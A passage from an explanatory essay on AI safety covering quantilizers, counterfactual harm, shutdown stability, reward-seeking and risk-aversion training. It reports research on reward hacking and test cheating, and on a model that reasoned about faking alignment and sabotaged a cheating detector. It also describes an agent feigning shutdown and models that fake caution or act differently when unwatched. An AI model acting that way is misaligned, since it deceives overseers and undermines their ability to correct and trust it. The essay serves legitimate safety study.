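Suppose k = 0.001 and the top 1% of demonstrations have a mean proxy reward of 0.9. The guarantee for choosing among them is 0.8. If the top 0.1% have a mean proxy reward of 0.95, the guarantee for choosing among those is only −0.05. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the related objection that lowering q appears to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

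The best strategy also depends on the direction in which the proxy's error is limited. Carey proves that if the proxy can overstate true utility by at most a known amount but understate it by any amount, either full optimisation or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers achieved more true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game, which was the only task where quantilizers had any theoretical guarantee.

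Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose a fraction f of all states is corrupt and at least a fraction 1 − δ has a true reward above δ. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most f/(1−δ), so its expected true reward is at least δ(1 − f/(1−δ)). This lower bound is largest when δ = 1 − √f, which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. In the longer version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues note that the bound is vacuous if there are as many corrupt states as states that pass the threshold.

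Another experiment used a small grid world with one corrupt tile. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009. The quantilizing agent with δ = 0.8 averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.77. Its true reward varied widely between runs because it sometimes settled on the corrupt tile.

The cap weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If a 10% quantilizer makes ten decisions separately, a harmful sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in such repeated settings and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

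*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize. According to MIRI, a quantilizer may avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution.

Under distribution shift, a quantilizer is only as safe as the trusted policy in the new situation. Suppose human couriers block a fire exit on one trip in 10,000 in familiar buildings. A 1% quantilizer that uses the couriers as its trusted policy would block one on at most 1% of trips. In a building with unmarked exits, where the couriers would block one on 2% of trips, the same calculation gives a limit of 200%, which provides no protection.

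## Harm that a correct score does not prevent

Even if the reward always equals what the affected person wants, an agent that maximizes it can still do harm that it could have avoided without earning less reward. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows this with two drugs for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. The mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who turn out to be allergic to it. With either drug, 80% of patients survive.

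If a patient's utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, both drugs have an expected utility of 0.8. An agent with this utility as its reward has no reason to prefer either drug. But the mild drug never kills anyone, while the risky drug kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment.

### Measuring counterfactual harm

Counterfactual harm is how much worse off someone is than they would have been had the agent taken a default action, which here is to give no treatment. If U is the person's utility after the agent's action and U₀ is what it would have been after the default action, then

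harm = max(0, U₀ − U)

benefit = max(0, U − U₀)

Nobody can observe U₀ once the agent has acted, so the definition averages over its possible values. The expected harm is 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the risky one, and the expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both drugs, which matches the rise in the survival rate from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

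They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how heavily harm counts against an action. The mild drug still scores 0.8, but the risky drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses the mild drug for any positive λ.

To compute this penalty, the agent needs a causal model of what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. A clinical trial cannot provide this model, because each patient either gets the drug or does not. For either drug, the survival rates of 50% and 80% are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the highest expected harm consistent with the data. This is 0.2 for both drugs, so the agent would again have no reason to choose the mild one.

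### Why retraining does not help

Designers could instead give a lower reward for a death after the risky drug than for a death after the mild one. This works as long as the risky drug remains the more harmful one. Richens and colleagues prove that no such fix works under every distribution shift. For any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, some shift makes the objective "strictly harmful", meaning that an agent can maximise it by taking one action when another has at least as much expected utility for the person and less expected harm.

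The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default. For any two of these three actions, each action's best outcome must be better for the person than the other's worst outcome. For example, the condition fails for a patient who would rather die with treatment than live without it.

The proof uses worlds with the same survival rates but different harm. Suppose half of all patients survive whether they get no treatment, drug A or drug B. Whether drug B kills a patient is independent of whether that patient would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.25. Drug A's expected harm is 0.5 in a world where it kills exactly the patients who would have lived untreated, and 0 in a world where it kills exactly those who would have died anyway.

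An objective based on outcomes gives drug A the same score in both worlds. If that score is at least as high as drug B's, the agent can choose drug A in the world where A is more harmful. If it is lower, the agent chooses drug B in the world where B is more harmful. Retraining does not help, because the agent can learn the survival rates perfectly and still lack the information it needs. Clipped and saturating rewards also depend only on outcomes, so the theorem covers them too.

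The theorem shows that a harmful shift exists, but not that one is likely. The proof also limits which actions the agent can choose, but the theorem as stated omits this restriction. Without it, an objective that rewards only the default action would make the agent useless but would be a counterexample, because the default action never causes harm by this definition.

An objective equal to the person's own utility is strictly harmful only when two actions are exactly tied, as the two drugs are. But a near tie is hardly better. If the risky drug saved 80.1% of patients, the agent would choose it and add about 10 percentage points of harm to raise survival by 0.1 points.

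### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Richens and colleagues also apply their definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a model from a meta-analysis of clinical trials to predict how much a daily dose improves a patient's symptoms, and they measure harm relative to taking no drug. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose halves the expected harm and reduces the average improvement by only 0.2%. A still lower dose cuts the expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by 2%.

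With the parameters they give, though, the best dose gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of only about 0.005 points. Cutting that harm by 90% means giving up about 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 44. They consider values of 10 and 100, on the grounds that medical treatments should have a high ratio of benefit to harm.

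An objective that penalises variance also favours lower doses in this model, because higher doses have more variable effects. Richens and colleagues then add a shift that makes outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and much less among treated patients. They report that under this shift the risk-averse agent always picks a dose that does less good and more harm than the dose with the best average effect.

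The risk-averse dose could do more or less harm than 19.3 mg, depending on whether the same random factor determines both the new variation and each patient's response to the drug. If it does, the expected harm is about 0.10 points at 19.3 mg and up to 0.14 at the risk-averse dose. If the factors are separate, as in the paper's printed equation, the expected harm is about 0.88 points at 19.3 mg and as low as 0.56 at the risk-averse dose. Both versions produce the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, so no trial could distinguish them.

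Risk aversion can also prevent an agent from helping. In another of their examples, Alice has made an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it for $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade would leave the variance of her return unchanged. It rescales or cancels the investment instead, depending on how risk-averse it is. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20.

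### Disputes over the definition

The amount of harm depends on the default action. If guidelines require a doctor to give the mild drug, that is the natural default, and a doctor who gives nothing causes an expected harm of 0.3. A passer-by with no duty to treat anyone causes no harm by doing nothing. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking about harm, just as researchers running a drug trial choose what to compare the drug with.

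A default can also become unsafe under distribution shift. If the delivery robot's default action is to stop where it is, this is harmless in a wide corridor but could lead to deaths in front of a fire exit. The harm would still be 0 under the definition.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. But the harm-averse agent also counts utility, so it would withhold the risky drug only if λ were above 3. Beckers and colleagues compare each action with all the alternatives and count harm only if the person ends up below a default level of utility. By their measure, the mild drug harms 16% of patients, because four fifths of the 20% who die on it would have survived with the risky drug. The risky drug harms 20%. Richens and colleagues reply that a drug that fails to save a patient is less effective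 rather than harmful.

Some statisticians reject counterfactual treatment rules altogether. Dawid and Senn call them "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, such rules generally let more people die. For example, if only the risky drug is available and λ is 4, the agent withholds it. Of every 100 patients, this spares 10 whom the drug would have killed but lets 40 die whom it would have saved.

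Another objection is that comparisons of harm can go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis:

- with no treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis
- with strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis
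- with weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. An agent guided by these proportions could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. This cycle arises because Sawant and Stensrud count the patients who do worse without measuring how much worse they do. The penalty of Richens and colleagues measures the amount. An agent that uses it switches treatments only if expected utility rises, so it cannot cycle even if each new treatment becomes the next default.

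Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove that preferences about harm can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, provided they cover everything that could have happened to a person as well as what did. They also respond to an example in which such preferences lead someone to play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death instead of 1 in 7. Their response applies the same numbers to cash bail, where demanding bail would raise the share of defendants who are not rearrested from 83% to 86%. If the outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm that bail causes.

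### Harm to one person and harm to many

For any default action, the harm to one person cannot exceed the range of that person's utility. If a patient's utility is either 0 or 1, an agent can cause a harm of at most 1. But the agent's designers do not set this range, and shrinking the agent's rewards does not narrow it.

Harm also adds up across people. If an agent gives the risky drug to 10,000 patients, about 1,000 die who would have lived without treatment. Limiting the harm to each person therefore limits the total only if the agent can affect a limited number of people. Beckers and colleagues add that a simple total can be misleading, since harming 1,000 people from one poor minority seems worse than harming 1,000 people chosen at random. They suggest an extra penalty for harm that falls disproportionately on one group.

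Engineers can also limit expected harm directly. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for software that helps human experts make predictions. The software causes harm when an expert using it makes a mistake they would not have made alone. The method looks for settings that keep expected harm below a limit the user chooses.

### When an agent still shuts down

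The theorem about outcome-based objectives shows that some shift causes harm. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask when an agent stays safe after a small shift. They focus on whether the agent shuts down, because a power-seeking agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. In their model, the agent is safe once it reaches a state such as "off", which it can never leave.

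To measure how far apart two worlds are, they start with the distance between two states. For each action, they compare the immediate rewards and the probabilities of the next states:

d(s, s′) = largest value over all actions of [c × difference in reward + (1 − c) × W]

The weight c lies between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance d it moves. Because W depends on d, the definition of d is recursive, and two states are close only if they also lead to similar rewards at every later step. Each state has a closest counterpart in the other world, and the distance between the two worlds is the largest distance between a state and its counterpart.

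Unlike total variation distance, this measure can be small for a one-millimetre error in a robot's position, as long as the robot's prospects are nearly the same from both positions. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 also divides every distance by 1,000, so smaller rewards make two worlds look closer without changing what happens in them.

Gunter and colleagues consider agents whose policies are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy that loses less than ε compared with the best one reaches the state "off" within N steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar world, every policy that loses less than ε/2 reaches "off" within N + 1 steps on average. The theorem requires that no other state in the new world be too similar to "off". If the theorem is to cover worlds up to 0.0001 apart, for example, every other state must be more than 0.01 away from "off".

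This condition excludes agents that "play dead". Suppose the delivery robot used to switch itself off after its round, but a software update sends it into standby instead. At each step in standby, it has a one-in-a-million chance of restarting. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, standby is at most about 0.0001 away from "off", and a smaller chance of restarting would reduce this distance further. The robot does its round as before and then seems to be off, but after about a million steps on average it starts driving again. In Gunter and colleagues' construction, every route to "off" now leads to standby, so no policy can shut the agent down permanently.

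The theorem does not specify how similar the worlds have to be, and Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted change may be extremely small. Their definition of safety also allows an agent to do damage or resist shutdown for a while before it stops. Adding a small chance of shutdown to every step would make any agent safe by this definition.

A separate result applies to a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and does not require a known reward function. It limits how much a small change can reduce the probability that the model eventually shuts down. If the model has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step and there is one "off" state, the probability of eventual shutdown can fall by up to about 10,100 times the size of the change, so a change of 0.00001 could lower it by about 10 percentage points. The size of a change is a sum over all states and actions, and a language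 model has an enormous number of them.

It also includes how far the model's internal representations of its inputs move between testing and use. As models get better at telling a test from real use, these representations are likely to move further apart, which weakens the guarantee.

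## When the learned goal is not the training reward

The shutdown theorem of Gunter and colleagues covers agents that come close to maximising a known reward function, but training may produce an agent that pursues something else. In training, phones log a parcel only when the delivery robot brings it to a lobby. The robot might learn to pursue delivering parcels, getting phones to log them, visiting lobbies, or the reward itself. Each of these goals produces the same behaviour and score in training, but they lead to different behaviour in the building where phones log deliveries too early.

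The hope that a bounded training reward limits what an agent wants rests on this argument:

1. Designers keep the training reward within fixed limits.
2. The trained agent wants the training reward.
3. What the agent wants therefore stays within those limits.

Researchers disagree about the second premise.

### How reward shapes an agent

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the second premise is usually false for agents trained with methods such as PPO. After a high reward, these methods adjust the agent's network to make the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose an agent gets a reward for putting litter in a bin. While it works, its network processes the litter, the bin and the route between them, so the adjustment strengthens habits of finding and binning litter. Turner sees no more reason to expect the agent to want reward than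 to expect an agent trained in a blue room to want blue walls.

Turner argues that selecting agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness without producing people who try to maximise it. Turner adds that an agent that already values clean rooms and understands how training works has a reason not to press its own reward button, because doing so would strengthen the habit of pressing buttons and make the agent worse at cleaning.

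If Turner is right, cutting a reward from 1,000 to 1 changes how strongly training adjusts the network without making the agent value a second clean room less than the first.

The best reply comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments on the essay. He argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore trying to do the task, so training will tend to select the reward-focused policy. The two policies earn the same only if reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano calls "an extremely strong condition". Whenever a grader passes bad work, the reward-focused policy gains an advantage. Christiano also thinks humans are weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward.

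This reply is stronger for language models. Their pretraining text describes reinforcement learning, so they may already reason about graders when their own reinforcement learning begins, and that training can strengthen such reasoning. Turner left this possibility open in 2022 and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, although he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

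### Reward-seeking in a language model

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of synthetic documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

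| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The experimenters also gave the models conflicting beliefs about coding style, such as whether the grader or the users preferred a certain kind of loop. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When neither party in the conflict was the grader, the results changed little. This suggests that training made the models more responsive to graders in particular, not just to whatever the documents said. The tested versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

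This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model seek its grader's approval, but it does not settle the dispute with Turner. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. If approval is only a means, bounding the reward does not limit how much the model wants of its final goal. For example, a model that wants paperclips and seeks approval to survive training still wants as many paperclips as before.

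Even a model whose goal is reward itself may not be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* treats some forms of reward-seeking as the leading candidate for an unintended motive that developers could satisfy easily. The o3 experiments show which party a model sides with, but not how much reward would be enough.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn a goal that has nothing to do with graders. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched its reward only in training. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, where the only reward came from a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and monsters but often ran past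 the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

Each level offered no reward beyond its one coin. This limited how much reward the agents could lose by missing the coin, but it did not train them to pursue it.

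The more recent paper *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines whether the learned goal can be predicted. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a different object. Afterwards, they put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

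The agents had consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen in training. Scores fitted to an agent's choices between some pairs of objects predicted which object it chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, agents also kept some of their preference for the first object's features, even if the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

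Every agent received 1 for reaching its object and −0.1 for any other step, so they all had the same reward range. The differences in what they pursued came from the objects and their order. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. This is progress towards forecasting learned goals, though so far only for small networks in 8×8 mazes.

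Language models can fail in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was correct for every question, but the models learned to pick the first option. Further training on questions without this pattern reversed the tendency, though unevenly.

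### Misalignment from pass-or-fail rewards

Developers now train many language models on tasks that a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A model can't learn from a reward that never varies, so this is about as simple and narrow as a reward can be. If narrow rewards were enough to produce safe goals, these models should be among the safest.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on such tasks, as the researchers expected. They told a pretrained model about possible cheats, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to those cheats. For example, a program could exit with a code that signalled success before any test had run.

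At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12% of the time. Safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in coding work.

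Preventing the cheating reduced the model's other misbehaviour, as did making the safety training more varied or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. This last method, called inoculation prompting, reduced the other misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated on almost every task.

The experiment shows that a narrow reward range does not prevent broad misalignment. A successful cheat earned no more than an honest pass, but the model still learned behavior much worse than cheating. The inoculation result is stronger evidence, because the models with and without the special prompt received the same rewards for the same cheats but learned different things. The difference depended on what the cheating meant in context, which the size of the reward does not reflect.

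The researchers did not compare pass-or-fail rewards with rewards that have a wider range, so their experiment does not show that bounding rewards is useless or harmful. They also supplied the cheats and chose tasks on which the cheats worked, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards what the grader favoured by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a copy that had learned to cheat. They also caution that inoculation prompting only partly solves the problem and can still have unwanted effects in new situations.

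Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that, before reinforcement learning, developers give the model a fairly harmless motive that is compatible with cheating, such as wanting a high score on the current task. If the model then cheats, training may strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one. Developers could later neutralise the motive by satisfying it. For this to work, the motive itself must be satiable before reinforcement learning begins.

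### Training a satiable goal directly

Forethought also tries to shape the AI's goals instead of relying on a bounded reward. It aims to give the AI the utility function from the $394 example, 1 − e^(−αw).

Several of its suggested methods are already common. Developers could describe risk aversion in the document that sets out how their model should behave, fine-tune the model on synthetic documents about cautious AIs, or train it to give cautious answers to hypothetical choices. They could also add a "steering vector", a fixed adjustment to the network's internal activity, while the model is in use.

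Two further methods involve real payments. In the first, the AI chooses between gambles such as $4 for sure and a 50% chance of $10. Developers train it towards the cautious choice, run the gamble and let the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. The second adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, with amounts chosen so that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility. For example, if an episode's total reward R lies between 0 and 1, developers could pay

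−(1/α) × ln(1 − 0.98R)

With α = 0.01, the AI would get $67 for a reward of 0.5 and $391 for a reward of 1. Its utility from the payment is then 0.98R, so it values the payments from two plans equally if they have the same expected reward, such as a certain 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1. An AI that cared only about the average payment would prefer the second plan, which pays about $196 on average.

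This method needs an upper limit on total reward because the utility function has one. But the method fails if rewards are pass-or-fail. If the only possible payments are $0 and $391, every AI that prefers more money to less will maximise its chance of passing, whatever its attitude to risk. Cautious and reckless AIs would therefore be indistinguishable in training unless the tasks also gave partial credit.

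### Reasons for optimism, and doubts

Forethought thinks risk aversion may be easier to instil than obedience. Graders may not be able to tell whether a million lines of code follow the user's instructions, but they can calculate which of two gambles a given utility function favours. With this particular function, the correct choice does not depend on how much money the AI already has.

Risk aversion is also compatible with many different goals. Training an AI to follow instructions requires it to learn roughly one goal, whereas an AI that wants to make paperclips may still be safe to work with if it is risk-averse enough about resources. This weakens the worry that misaligned goals far outnumber aligned ones, but does not remove it, because for each risk-averse AI there is a possible reckless one with the same goal that could pass the same training by pretending to be risk-averse.

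The remaining hope is that an AI becomes risk-averse early in training, before it understands its training or forms long-term goals, because at that stage it has no reason to fake caution. In an experiment Forethought cites, one pass through 32 examples was enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse.

Commenters on Forethought's proposal mostly doubted that risk aversion would persist far from training. One found it somewhat implausible that an AI badly misaligned in other respects would have kept this trait. The same commenter also worried that the trait might generalize too broadly, since an AI that avoided every risk might never accept a deal. Another, Alex Mallen, argued that an AI could fake risk aversion just as it could fake other goals.

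Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that he was not confident either, and that confidence would be hard to justify for any safety property. He wants risk aversion to be a failsafe in case ordinary alignment training fails, and thinks it is likely enough to work to justify larger experiments. He also conceded that a failsafe has to work in situations very unlike any in training. The proposal suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. This would expose an AI whose caution fades as the prizes grow, but an AI that was faking caution would probably pass, because it has the same reason to pretend at $100,000 as at $1,000.

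### Experiments on risk aversion

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested for the first kind of failure. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose cautiously between gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it choices with astronomically large prizes, where a safe option stood for cooperating with humans and a risky option stood for rebelling.

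| Training method | Chose the safe option at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |

The effect carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and the team found similar effects in four other models. This is a large change for such simple training. But a model that chooses safely 70% of the time, independently each time, has only about a 3% chance of choosing safely ten times in a row. The prizes were also hypothetical, so the models might act differently if they had a real chance to seize resources.

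Ordinary training can change attitudes to risk as well. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that the newest models are mostly becoming less risk-averse. In one test, they offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens, and estimated the payment at which each model switched to the sure option. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral.

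Such small gambles cannot rule out the kind of caution that Forethought wants. If the tokens were dollars, its example AI with α = 0.01 would switch at $9.50, almost exactly where GPT-5.6 did. That AI's caution becomes clear only with larger prizes. It would accept $69 in place of a 50% chance of $1,000, while a risk-neutral AI would want $500. Mikaelson and colleagues varied payoff sizes in other tests, and they report that GPT-5.6 Sol treats choices in many settings as plain arithmetic. Developers therefore should not expect strong risk aversion to appear by itself.

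Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, but also less consistent. Its switching point moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the offers together or one at a time, while those of three competing models did not move. This makes it a poor candidate for a failsafe, because its caution depends on how a question is laid out. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures show the opposite.

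### How far alignment training carries over

Evidence from other alignment training suggests that the choice of examples matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

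The same criticism applies to training on small gambles and testing on large ones, because the test closely resembles the training. A model might learn to answer lottery questions without becoming cautious about power. Training on documents that explain why an AI should prefer a modest, reliable payment might generalise further, although Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical behaviour, not attitudes to risk.

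Such training may also achieve less when the model is aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of them. They suggest that training may then change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. A model trained this way on gambles could learn only that graders like cautious answers, and would have no reason to stay cautious once it believed nobody was grading it.
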